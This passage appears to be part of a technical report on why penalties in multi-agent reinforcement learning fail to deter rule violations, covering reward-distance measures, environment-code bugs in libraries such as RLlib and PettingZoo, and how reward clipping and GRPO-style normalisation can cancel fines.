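If all m agents share a fine F equally, the violator gets F/m back. A fine of 3 therefore costs it 2.25 in the group of four discussed earlier, where it still deters, but only 1.5 in a group of two. With a detection probability of 0.5, the expected cost in the smaller group is 0.75, less than the gain of 1. For a gain g and a detection probability p, deterrence requires

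pF(1 − 1/m) > g.

In the field, the fine has to exceed 2.67 with four agents and 4 with two. If the environment shares the fine only among the other agents, the violator loses all of it, and the minimum fine no longer depends on the number of agents.

The shares that agents receive from each other's fines change their returns but not their compliance gaps, so returns can be misleading:

| Rule for each detected violation | Each agent's return if all four violate | Compliance gap |
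|---|---|---|
| No fine | h + 1 | −1 |
| Violator pays 3 | h − 0.5 | +0.5 |
| The other three pay 1 each | h − 0.5 | −1 |
| Violator pays 3, shared among all four | h + 1 | +0.125 |
| Violator pays 3, shared among the other three | h + 1 | +0.5 |

Early in training, when most agents violate, the misdirected fine would clearly change average returns even though it doesn't change behaviour. The shared fines deter violations, but they would not change average returns because the transfers sum to zero across the group. For the same reason, the shared fines vanish entirely if every agent trains on a common reward.

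### Measuring the difference between two rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged. For deterministic games, *ARMS* (2026) proves the broader result that best responses and Nash equilibria stay the same if each agent's new reward function ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the old one. This result doesn't hold in general when detection is random. In the field, an undetected violation ranks above compliance, and compliance above a detected violation, whether the fine is 1.5 or 3. But at a detection probability of 0.5, the compliance gap is −0.25 with the smaller fine and +0.5 with the larger.

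For games too complex to check by hand, there are distances that measure how far two reward functions differ beyond such harmless changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, which ignores potential-based shaping and positive scaling. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form,

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

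where the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping has lowered the reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it has lowered the average R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

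A small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose under one by following the best policy for the other. A large distance doesn't guarantee such a loss, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference, regardless of the reward.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances that account for the environment's dynamics. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it bounds the possible loss from below as well as from above. It also ignores differences that average out over the next state. For example, the STARC distance between a guaranteed fine of 1.5 and a 50% chance of a fine of 3 is zero, while the EPIC distance can be above zero if the next state records whether the environment detected the violation. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments,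 the correlation with actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

A designer can use these distances to compare the reward with and without the sanction. If the STARC distance is zero, the sanction can't change the agent's preference between any two policies, so it can't deter. A sanction that produces a positive distance may still fail.

In the field example, the size of one STARC distance does not by itself show whether a fine deters violations. Suppose agents face the same choice repeatedly and can also rest, which earns 1 less than the permitted harvest. To compare the rewards with and without the fine, this distance subtracts the average reward of the options from each set, scales both results to length 1 and takes the straight-line distance between them, which can be at most 2. An expected fine of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.19, but violating is still the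 best option. An expected fine of 1.5 gives a distance of 1 and makes complying best.

Distances estimated from samples are even harder to interpret. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the reward's exact opposite. They attribute the error to noise that can only increase the estimate, and note that the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. A designer could measure the same error by including a shaped copy of the original reward in the comparison.

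EPIC also needs a sample that covers most transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper proposes an alternative, SRRD, which adds further averages to the standard form to make it more robust to missing transitions. Sanctions make the problem worse because violations may be rare. If a random policy seldom reaches the forbidden patch, the rewards with and without the fine agree on nearly every sampled transition, so the distance is small even if the fine changes which action is best at the patch.

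### Why several learners need more than this

EPIC and STARC assume one agent in an environment with fixed dynamics. In a Markov game, an agent's reward also depends on actions it doesn't choose. If a designer treats the four agents' joint action as a single agent's choice, the EPIC distance between the misdirected fine in the field and no fine is 0.35, computed with expected fines and uniformly random actions. Yet that fine doesn't change any agent's best response.

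The designer can avoid this by fixing the other agents' policies and treating them as part of the environment. The misdirected fine then has a distance of zero, as it should. But that result, like the compliance gap, holds only for those policies. The gap is usually more useful, because its sign shows whether complying yields more reward than violating.

Games also lack a single best policy to use as a benchmark. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is about inferring rewards from behaviour, notes that a game can have several equilibria that give an agent different returns. The return an agent loses by training on the wrong reward then depends on which equilibrium the group reaches. Skalse and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future work. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes EPIC, STARC and a related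 distance, DARD, but gives no multi-agent version of any of them.

One way to avoid the problem is to add a term to the game that favours randomness in the agents' choices, which can leave only one equilibrium. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does this for two-player games and gives conditions under which the rewards can be worked out from equilibrium play. When those conditions fail, a set of reward functions is consistent with the same play. If the rewards with and without a sanction both belong to that set, the sanction does not change the equilibrium.

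## Finding where environment code loses or misdirects a penalty

A fine of the right size, aimed at the right agent, can still fail because of how a programmer wrote the environment. In the harvesting field, correct code takes only a few lines:

```
rewards = {i: harvest(i) for i in agents}
for i in agents:
    if took_from_patch(i) and random() < 0.5:
        rewards[i] -= 3
return observations, rewards, infos
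```

The first line gives each agent its harvest, h or h + 1, and the loop deducts the fines. Most of the faults below are small changes to code like this. Most of the documented cases involve ordinary rewards, so they show only that the same kind of mistake happens. Three involve penalties: negative reward terms in a StarCraft benchmark, a missing penalty for stalling in Pong, and a fine for illegal moves that a software manual describes.

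### Penalties that never enter the reward

The simplest fault, mentioned earlier, is to record the fine without deducting it:

```
if took_from_patch(i) and random() < 0.5:
    infos[i]["fine"] = 3
    log("fined", i, 3)
```

The log names the right agents and the right amounts, but the compliance gap stays at −1.

Some libraries move individual rewards into "infos" on purpose. RLlib, the reinforcement learning library in the Ray software framework, lets users combine several agents into a group, which some algorithms require. According to Ray's *Multi-agent environments*, RLlib then adds up the group's rewards and keeps the individual ones only in "infos". In the field, this preserves the incentive, because a violation still raises the group's total by 1 and lowers it by 1.5 on average. But if the code mistakenly fines a neighbour in the same group, the total is the same and the fine still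 deters, which hides the mistake. The bug would matter only if somebody trained the agents on their individual rewards.

A log can also show the wrong rewards when the environment assigns them correctly. In *Rewards leaks to different multi agent policies in training only*, a thread on Ray's forum, a user reported that one agent's policy seemed to receive another agent's rewards during training, although the rewards were correct when the user ran the game by hand. The user traced the problem to the way RLlib calculated its multi-agent metrics. Someone later asked in the thread whether the bug affected training or only the displayed numbers. A bug that affects only the displayed numbers could make a correctly applied fine appear under the wrong agent's name.

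A penalty can also depend on a setting that is off unless the user changes it:

```
def __init__(self, use_fines=False):
    self.use_fines = use_fines
...
if self.use_fines and took_from_patch(i) and random() < 0.5:
    rewards[i] -= 3
```

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has an option with a similar effect. In this benchmark, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI, and all the agents receive a single team reward. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), by default the team gains reward for damaging and killing enemy units and for winning, and can lose reward for taking damage, losing units and being defeated.

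SMAC's code also has an option that drops negative terms. It appears to be on by default, in which case agents trained with the standard settings lose no reward for the damage they take. The paper's account of the reward doesn't mention the option, so anyone who relies on these penalties should print its value in the installed version. In outline, such an option works like this:

```
if only_positive:
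    reward = gains
else:
    reward = gains - losses
```

A researcher who added a fine to `losses` could watch the code calculate it correctly and still train agents that never pay it.

SMAC results don't reveal which reward the agents trained on. The main measure is the share of battles won, and Samvelyan and colleagues allow users to adjust the reward through settings. Another option replaces the whole reward with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which also removes any separate penalty for losing units. (The agents still have a reason to protect their units, because a smaller army is less likely to win.)

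Sometimes the code has no penalty for the behavior. PettingZoo's *Release Notes* (2023) record that its versions of Pong had no penalty for stalling the game forever until June 2021, when the developers added a timer to encourage players to serve. Before then, a player about to lose points could stall to avoid losing them.

### Overwritten and misdirected penalties

In the next fault, the code deducts the fine and then replaces the whole reward:

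```
rewards[i] -= 3              # the fine
...
rewards[i] = harvest(i)      # should add, not replace
```

This is harder to spot than a fine that is only logged, because a programmer who printed the reward between these two lines would see the correct amount.

An older tic-tac-toe example from Ray's manual, which a user quotes in the forum thread *MultiAgentEnv Delayed rewards*, adds 5 to the winner's reward but sets the loser's to −5. That works if the loser's entry is empty. In a game with fines, the same pattern would erase any fine the loser had incurred in the same step.

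The current version of the example penalizes a player for choosing an occupied square, but Ray's *Multi-agent environments* gives three different amounts for this penalty: 5 in the text, 1 in a code comment, and 0.5 in the code itself. The 5 may be left over from the older version, in which wins and losses were also worth 5.

An illegal move in this game gains nothing and uses up the player's turn, so even a fine of 0.5 should deter it. But the difference would matter for a violation that gained the player 1. If the environment detected every violation, a fine of 5 would deter it, a fine of 1 would leave the player indifferent, and a fine of 0.5 would be too small. Someone who relied on the written description would expect a compliance gap of +4 when the real one was −0.5.

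A fine can also reach the wrong agent. The following code uses an agent's position in one list to look up a name in another:

```
for k, i in enumerate(active_agents):
    if took_from_patch(i) and random() < 0.5:
        rewards[all_agents[k]] -= 3
```

While agents A, B, C and D are all active, the two lists match and the code fines the right agents. If A leaves, B moves to the first position in the active list, so the code charges B's fines to A, C's to B and D's to C. A test that covers only the start of an episode would miss this error.

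Turn-based games can go wrong in a similar way, because the code changes the current player in the middle of a step. The tic-tac-toe example handles this correctly:

```
reward = {current_player: -0.5}
current_player = opponent
```

If a programmer swapped these two lines, the opponent would receive the penalty for the illegal move. A player's only reason to avoid illegal moves would then be the lost turn.

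PettingZoo's developers fixed a fault of this kind in Waterworld, a game in which agents called pursuers collect food and avoid poison. According to an entry in the release notes for version 1.22.3 (December 2022), the code had selected the wrong pursuer when adding rewards. The entry refers to rewards in general, so it doesn't establish that any penalty went to the wrong pursuer.

### Penalties that depend on the order of events

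Agents in many games act simultaneously, but ordinary code processes their actions one after another. Suppose that agents in the field can spend their turn punishing violators, and the code handles everything in one loop:

```
seen = []
for i in agents:
    if actions[i] == "take":
        seen.append(i)
    if actions[i] == "punish":
        for j in seen:
            rewards[j] -= 3
```

A punisher can only fine agents that come earlier in the list. If C always punishes, A and B lose 3 for each violation and have a compliance gap of +2, while D is never fined and has a gap of −1. Shuffling the list at each step would treat the agents equally, but half of all violations would go unpunished on average, leaving a gap of +0.5. Recording all the violations in one loop and applying all the punishments in a second fixes the problem.

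The *PettingZoo* paper reports a related bug that went unnoticed for years in a widely used open-source version of Cleanup. An agent's cleaning beam extends up to five tiles and stops at the first piece of waste. The code always fires the agents' beams in the same order. If two agents aim along the same line, the first removes the nearer piece, and the second's beam can then pass over that tile and reach the waste behind it. Swapping the agents' labels, without changing their positions or actions, can therefore change which waste they remove.

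This case involves cleaning, but a fining beam that stops at its first target could have the same problem. If the first agent's hit removed the target from the grid, the second agent's beam would continue and could hit a bystander. Whether the bystander was fined would then depend on the order of the agents' labels.

The order of the agents' actions and changes in the environment can also matter. In Pursuit, another game that the *PettingZoo* paper examined, eight agents try to surround 30 randomly moving targets, and each agent that helps capture a target earns a reward of 5. The original code moved the agents, then the targets, and then checked for captures. Agents could therefore surround a target and earn nothing because it moved before the check.

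The repair swapped two lines so that the check came before the targets moved. Agents trained with Ape-X DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, then earned 22.03% more reward on average over four runs. Agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, earned 16.12% more. Some of the increase may not come from better learning, because the repaired game also rewards captures that the original would have missed, so the same play could earn more. The paper describes the original order as a legitimate way to make the game harder, although it also treats the case as a reward defect.

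No penalty was involved in Pursuit, but the same order of events can weaken one. Suppose the code for the harvesting field finds violations by looking for bare ground:

```
apply(actions)
regrow(patch)
violations = bare_tiles(patch)
```

If 40% of the tiles regrow before the check, the detection probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the expected fine falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Because the gain from a violation is 1, agents would then gain on average by violating, even though the environment would still correctly fine every violation it found.

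### Fines that arrive between an agent's turns

In a turn-based game, an agent may be fined during another agent's turn. The interface then has to store the fine until it can pass it to the learner with the action that was punished.

PettingZoo's main interface lets one agent act at a time and keeps two kinds of reward. As the PettingZoo manual explains, the `rewards` dictionary holds only what each agent received from the most recent step, by whichever agent. The `last()` function returns everything the current agent has received since it last acted. Suppose A violates, C fines it two turns later, and D's turn brings A nothing:

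| After this agent's turn | A's entry in `rewards` | A's total since it last acted |
|---|---|---|
| A | h + 1 | h + 1 |
| B | 0 | h + 1 |
| C | −3 | h − 2 |
| D | 0 | h − 2 |

When A's turn comes again, `last()` returns the correct total, h − 2. A training program that reads A's entry in `rewards` right after A's turn would record h + 1 and miss the fine. This mistake is easy to overlook because the harvest rewards would all be correct.

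The total from `last()` is the reward for A's previous action, not the one it is about to choose. A program that pairs it with the next action credits each reward to the action after the one that earned it, and leaves the final reward with no action to pair with. A fine near the end of the episode could then be lost.

RLlib handles waiting agents differently, and its behaviour has changed. In the forum thread *Different step space for different agents*, a user reported that updating to Ray 1.5 removed an error about rewards for agents without a matching observation. Ray's *Environments* manual, from around version 2.10, states that RLlib adds up an agent's rewards until it needs to act again. So if an agent acts at step t and next acts at step t + 5, RLlib credits any rewards from the steps in between to the action at step t, as a reply in *Training for turn-based sequential games* explains.

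The current source code of Ray still works this way, with separate rules for several cases:

- If an agent acts and receives a new observation in the same step, the environment must also include a reward for it. Otherwise, RLlib raises an error.
- If an agent acts but receives no new observation, RLlib keeps the action open and adds any later rewards to it. The next observation completes the record.
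- If the agent's game ends while an action is open, RLlib copies the last observation and stores the accumulated reward. But if the environment has cut the agent's episode short, for example at a time limit, RLlib requires a real final observation and raises an error without one.
- If an agent receives rewards before its first observation, RLlib discards them, according to the documentation in the code.

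The last rule doesn't interfere with sanctions, because an agent that hasn't acted yet can't have violated anything. The first rule detects a missing reward but not a missing fine, because a reward of h + 1 is a valid entry.

The tic-tac-toe penalty relies on the second rule. After an illegal move, the environment penalizes the player who made it but sends an observation only to the opponent. RLlib holds the −0.5 reward until the penalized player's next turn and then stores it with the illegal move.

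This way of storing rewards can make temporary removal a much weaker penalty. Suppose an environment implements a 25-step time-out by giving the agent no observations until it returns. RLlib then stores all 25 steps as one step in that agent's record. A learner that discounts once per stored step will discount the first apple after the time-out as if it came only one step later.

An agent that collects h apples per step loses about 22h from a 25-step time-out if the learner discounts every step of the game at 0.99. If the time-out is stored as one step, the agent loses only about h, unless the episode is close to its end. For an agent that collects an apple every five steps, these losses are 4.4 and 0.2 apples. If half of all violations lead to a time-out and each violation gains one apple, the compliance gap is +1.2 in the first case and −0.9 in the second, even though the agent misses the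 same apples in both. To keep the full deterrent, the environment can continue to send observations during the time-out and ignore the agent's actions.

A PettingZoo environment shouldn't implement a time-out by marking the agent as done. According to the PettingZoo notes for version 1.12.0, an agent can't return to an episode once it is done, so a penalty meant to last 25 steps would last until the episode ends.

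### Fines for agents that have left

Some environments remove agents permanently, for example when a robot's battery runs out. If the environment detects a violation only after the violator has been removed, there may be no later reward from which to subtract the fine.

In PettingZoo, a departing agent gets one last turn, in which its only permitted action is `None`. The PettingZoo interface then deletes the agent's entries from its dictionaries. A later attempt to subtract 3 from the missing entry would normally crash the program. A programmer might prevent the crash like this:

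```
if i in rewards:
    rewards[i] -= 3
```

The program now runs, but removed agents never receive the penalty. RLlib's current code is stricter. According to the Ray source, it raises an error if the environment sends any reward to an agent whose game has already ended. The exception is when the whole episode ended earlier, because no further step is possible then. A check like the one above would also prevent that error, by hiding the problem from RLlib.

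A fine can also get lost at the moment of removal. In PettingZoo, an agent's final reward comes with its last turn, so this training loop would miss it:

```
obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.last()
if terminated or truncated:
    env.step(None)
    continue                 # skips the next line
store(agent, reward)
```

If a sanction both fines an agent and removes it, this loop drops the reward that contains the fine, so the agent would lose only what it could have earned by staying.

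An update to PettingZoo could cause a similar loss. Before version 1.12.0, released in October 2021, the list of agents in its interface for simultaneous moves contained those that had just acted. It now contains those that will act next. After the update, code that fines every agent on that list after each step would skip any agent whose violation had ended its game. The code should instead loop over the agents that submitted an action.

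If a share d of violators leave before their fine arrives, the expected fine in the field falls from 1.5 to 1.5(1 − d). The fine stops deterring violations once a third of violators escape it. If agents can choose when to leave, they could learn to violate and then leave before they are detected.

*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) studies the same difficulty for shared team rewards. An agent may sacrifice itself so that its team can succeed later, but it is no longer there to receive the reward. The paper calls this the posthumous credit assignment problem. It does not address penalties, but a late fine fails for the same reason, because the agent's record ends before the fine arrives and its return doesn't include the fine.

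The usual remedy is an artificial absorbing state, where a removed agent stays until the whole group's episode ends. The agent's actions have no effect there, but it still receives rewards, including any late fine. SMAC does this by keeping dead units in the game as agents that can only do nothing.

Cohen and colleagues argue that absorbing states force the learner to store and process data for agents that no longer affect anything, and that these extra inputs make learning harder. To demonstrate the effect on learning, they trained a small neural network to average up to ten numbers, with a fixed placeholder for each missing number. The network took longer to learn when there could be more placeholders. A network that used attention, a mechanism that can process a varying number of inputs, learned faster and handled the variation better.

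They also warn that what follows an agent's removal can be good or bad for the team, so the value of a single absorbing state is hard to estimate. For fines, this can remove the deterrent. Suppose agents always leave the field right after harvesting, half of them violate, and half of the violators are fined later. Ignoring discounting, the average future fine in the absorbing state is 0.75. A learner that uses the one-step advantage and sees only the absorbing state after the harvest would subtract about 0.75 from the advantage of both violating and complying. Violating would still look better by 1, even though only violators are fined.

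One solution is a separate absorbing state for each outcome. Cohen and colleagues point out that the outcome may not be known when an agent leaves. With a fine, though, the environment has a record of whether the agent has taken from the forbidden patch, so it can use one absorbing state for agents that may still be fined and another for the rest. It could also check for violations before the agent leaves and deduct the fine from its last reward.

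The paper's own solution, MA-POCA, uses attention instead of absorbing states. During training, it estimates the group's future reward from the agents still active and credits removed agents through that estimate. It performed much better than the standard methods on tasks where agents appear or disappear during an episode. But it requires a reward shared by the whole group, so it could account for a late fine on the group but not for one meant only for the removed agent.

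### Why a single total hides these faults

An environment usually returns one reward per agent per step, which combines everything that happened to the agent. An agent that receives 2 may have harvested 2 and not been fined, or harvested 5 and been fined 3. When harvests vary, it's hard to tell a missing fine from a good harvest, or a misdirected fine from a bad one. The sample program in WhiRL's *SMAC*, a copy of the SMAC benchmark's code repository, receives only one reward for the whole team, which doesn't show which unit's actions changed it.

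The *PettingZoo* paper gives this as the cause of the fault in Pursuit, where the order of the two lines made no obvious difference. It proposes treating the game as a sequence of turns and assigning each reward to the turn that produced it. The environment can have its own turn, in which it moves the targets or regrows the patch. In Pursuit, this separates what the pursuers earn by surrounding a target from what they gain or lose when the target moves. In a game with peer punishment, it would show that A's reward fell by 3 during C's turn.

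This helps with faults that involve order or other agents, but it doesn't separate everything. In the harvesting field, the environment could deduct the fine in the same turn as the harvest, and the harvest reward and fine would again appear as one amount. Giving the environment its own turn would solve this, but PettingZoo doesn't require it and environments rarely do it. The `last()` function and the interface for simultaneous moves also add the rewards together again before the learner receives them.

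The paper claims that its model would have made both of the bugs it describes impossible. That may be true, but the model doesn't stop a programmer from naming the wrong agent. The Waterworld fault occurred in one of PettingZoo's own environments, two years after the library introduced this model. The paper also proves that any game in the usual simultaneous form has an equivalent in its own form, and vice versa, so the model's advantage is that it makes mistakes easier to see. However, stepping through agents one at a time becomes slow in games with more than about 10,000 of them.

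A simpler approach, which works with either interface, is to record each source of reward separately and add them up once, at the end of the step:

```
parts[i]["harvest"] = harvest(i)
parts[i]["fine"] = -3 if fined(i) else 0
parts[i]["transfer"] = transfer(i)
...
rewards[i] = sum(parts[i].values())
```

If the log uses the same `parts` record, every fine it lists is also in the reward, provided that no later line changes the total. A fine charged to the wrong agent appears beside an agent that committed no violation, and a refund appears as a separate entry. The programmer has to compare these entries with an independent record of who did what, because a violation that the code fails to recognise doesn't appear in them. The record also covers only the environment's code, so it doesn't show whether a wrapper or the learner later clips or rescales the total.

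## Finding where the learning algorithm cancels a penalty

Even if the environment deducts the right fine from the right agent's reward, the training code usually clips, rescales or averages that reward before updating the policy. It does this partly because neural networks learn poorly from numbers of very different sizes. Some of these steps preserve the sign of the compliance gap, and others can reverse it.

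### Reward clipping

DeepMind researchers introduced reward clipping in 2013 for agents that learned to play Atari games. Scores differ widely between these games, so the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 to make the same learning settings work for all of them. A common variant changes only rewards outside the range from −1 to 1, replacing those above 1 with 1 and those below −1 with −1.

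Suppose the extra unit from the forbidden patch and the fine of 3 reach the learner as separate rewards, at different time steps. The gain still counts as 1, but the fine now counts as only 1. With a detection probability of 0.5, the expected fine is 0.5, so the compliance gap falls from +0.5 to −0.5 and violating the rule yields more expected reward than complying. Raising the fine doesn't help, because a fine of 300 also counts as 1. Even certain detection would only bring the gap to zero.

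If everything arrives in one step, the learner clips the total, and the result depends on the size of the permitted harvest:

| Permitted harvest | Complying | Undetected violation | Detected violation | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without clipping, the gap would be +0.5 in every row. Clipping strengthens the sanction in the middle row because it removes the gain from violating but leaves most of the fine.

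Clipping affects the fining beam in Harvest and Cleanup more, because it cuts the penalty from 50 to 1. The agents would then have to fine every violation just to cancel the gain of one apple, and the agent that fires would still lose 1, as it does without clipping.

Dividing all rewards by the same constant is a safer way to keep them small. Dividing by 3 turns the gain into 0.33 and the fine into 1, which leaves a gap of about +0.17.

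### Running reward normalisation and advantage normalisation

Running reward normalisation divides each reward by an estimate of how much returns have varied so far, usually their standard deviation. At any moment, this scales every reward by the same factor, so the ranking of actions does not change. If the code also subtracts the average reward, it shifts the reward at every step by the same amount, which can change the ranking when behaviour affects how long an episode lasts.

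Some libraries then clip the result, typically at 10, which can stop a rare, heavy fine from deterring violations. With the fine of 150, a detection probability of 0.01 and a permitted harvest of 1, returns have a standard deviation of about 10.6 while the agent violates half the time. The clipped fine is then worth about 108 in the original units, so the expected fine is 1.08 against a gain of 1. As violations become rarer, returns vary less and the clipping limit falls in the original units. Below a violation rate of about 43%, the expected fine drops under 1 and violating again has a higher expected reward than complying.

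Many PPO implementations normalise advantages before updating the policy, by subtracting the batch's mean advantage and dividing by its standard deviation. In a large batch, one episode barely changes either number, so if violating had a lower average advantage than complying before normalisation, it still does afterwards. But normalisation removes the size of the difference, so if little else varies, a compliance gap of 0.05 can produce as large an update as a gap of 5.

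In a small batch, a single fine can noticeably change the number that the learner divides by, and the ranking is no longer safe.

### Group-relative advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, uses small batches of this kind by design. It has no value network. As Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) set out in *GDPO*, the model produces a group of responses to the same question, and the advantage of response j is

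Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A fine that falls on every episode in the group lowers each reward and the group mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean cancels it exactly. This matters most when violations are very common. If detection is certain and an agent violates in 99% of episodes, about 85% of groups of 16 contain only violations, and the agent learns nothing about the fine from those groups.

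In a group of two, the size of the reward difference also disappears, because the better episode gets an advantage of +0.71 and the worse one −0.71 whatever the rewards are. In the harvesting field, an undetected violation earns 1 more than compliance and a detected one earns 2 less, but the resulting advantages are equal and opposite. So at a detection probability of 0.5, the average advantage of violating in a mixed pair is zero, even though the compliance gap is +0.5.

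At a detection probability of 0.4, the gap is still +0.2, but violations earn the higher reward in 60% of mixed pairs. Their average advantage is +0.14, so training encourages them. With groups of two, a fine deters violations only if the environment detects more than half of them, and increasing the fine beyond the gain from violating has no further effect. Groups of four still encourage violations at 0.4 if the agent violates half the time. The bias shrinks as groups grow because the standard deviation varies less between groups.

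Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. In the same pairs at 0.4, violating then has an average advantage of −0.1, which has the correct sign. But leaving out the division can cause other problems. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Without the division, the model learned the calls about as well as under ordinary GRPO, but it produced the correct format 0% of the time, down from 76%.

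### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* examines what happens when a learner adds several rewards together before normalising them. In its basic example, a group has two responses, and each response can earn two rewards worth 0 or 1. The totals can form six different pairs, but GRPO produces only two sets of advantages from them. The pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all become −0.71 and +0.71, and ties become zero. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that, in groups of three or more, an advantage computed this way depends only on the total, so it discards information about how the rewards traded off.

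*LightningRL* (2026) measures the loss with a "collapse ratio", the share of pairs within a group whose advantages are nearly equal. A designer could compute the same ratio for pairs of one violating and one compliant episode.

GDPO addresses this by normalising each reward separately within the group, adding the results, and then normalising the sum across the whole batch. If one response earns both rewards and the other neither, the advantages before the batch step are now ±1.41 instead of ±0.71. Advantages can still cancel, however. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the first reward is (1, 1, 0) across three responses and the second is (0, 0, 1). Each reward produces non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two sets are opposites and add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO produces non-zero advantages here.

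The experiments compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. For the tool-calling model, averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The mathematics runs rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before training | With GRPO | With GDPO | Too long with GRPO | Too long with GDPO |
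|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On this test, GDPO did better than GRPO in every row, losing less accuracy while shortening the responses, but no model regained its original accuracy. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some other tests.

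Other evidence on GDPO is mixed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used it to train an image generator on two rewards and improved both, whereas training on either one alone made the other worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four runs with variants of GDPO, none of which beat the existing method. One of them ran out of memory, and the log gives only brief diagnoses, so the failures are weak evidence about GDPO.

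Separate normalisation has a serious drawback for sanctions because it removes the size of the fine. Suppose a designer gives the harvest and the fine of 3 equal weight as separate rewards, half the episodes in a large group are violations, and the detection probability is 0.5. Violating then gets an average advantage of +1 from the harvest and −0.58 from the fine, so training encourages violation even though the compliance gap is +0.5. Raising the fine to 300 would not change the −0.58.

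No fine can deter violations under these conditions. After normalisation, each reward's effect depends on how closely it correlates with violating. Every violation brings the extra unit of harvest, but only some bring a fine, so the harvest correlates more closely with violating unless detection is certain, in which case the harvest and the fine cancel out.

The weight on the fine then determines its influence, as its size did before. In this example the weight must exceed 1.73, or 3.3 if 90% of episodes are violations. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) notes that fixed weights cannot enforce a threshold, and instead raises the weight on a constraint while the model violates it and lowers the weight once the model complies. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also adjusts weights during training, and applies them after normalisation. If the learner adds the penalties to the reward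 before normalising, changing one weight changes the shared standard deviation and therefore the influence of every other term.

A penalty weight can also be too large. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested weights from 100 to 1,000. The smallest gave the policy too little to learn from, the largest destabilised training, and the best version used 350.

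Separate normalisation also magnifies rare fines. If one episode in a group of 16 incurs a fine, that episode's advantage from the fine is −3.75, whether the fine is 3 or 0.003. If no episode incurs one, the standard deviation is zero, so the code needs a small constant in the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this safeguard for rewards that barely vary within a group.

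Liu and colleagues found that changing a reward's weight can have little effect. Cutting the weight on response length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B model's answers were too long. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though 12.3% of answers were then too long. A sanction could similarly withhold the whole harvest after a detected violation. In the field, at a detection probability of 0.5, this would deter violations if the permitted harvest were worth more than 1, provided the learner kept the result as a single reward and didn't use very small groups.

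### Common rewards

Many cooperative methods give every agent the same reward, usually the group's sum or mean. This changes which sanctions can work. With four agents in the field and the sum as the common reward, the gaps are:

| After each detected violation | Gap with individual rewards | Gap with a common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | −1 | −1 |
| The violator loses 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
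| The violator pays 3 to its teammates | +0.5 | −1 |
| A teammate loses 3 instead | −1 | +0.5 |

A payment between teammates cancels in the sum, so it no longer deters. A fine that leaves the group does lower the sum, and it deters whichever teammate the code charges. (Using the mean divides every gap in the last column by four, which doesn't change its sign.)

The fine also lowers a compliant agent's reward as much as the violator's. This doesn't change the compliant agent's own gap, but it adds noise. If all four agents violate half the time, each needs roughly four times as many episodes as it would with individual rewards to detect the same gap.

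A common reward can also remove the dilemma that the sanction was meant to solve. Each agent's return includes any harm it does to its teammates, so the agents may show restraint without a fine. A researcher who compared individual rewards without fines to a common reward with fines could mistake an effect of the common reward for an effect of the sanction.

### One advantage for a whole organisation

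In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) applied a common reward to teams of language-model agents. A "CEO" agent receives a task and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. The learner adds up the rewards of all the agents in a run and compares the total with those of other runs in a group of 16. It then applies the resulting advantage to every token the agents generated, without estimating what each agent contributed.

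Suppose one specialist breaks a rule and the run's total falls by 3. The update then makes everything the team wrote, including a colleague's objection, less likely than it would have been without the penalty. The training setup penalizes malformed and failed tool calls. If these penalties enter the shared total, agents that made no mistakes are penalized too.

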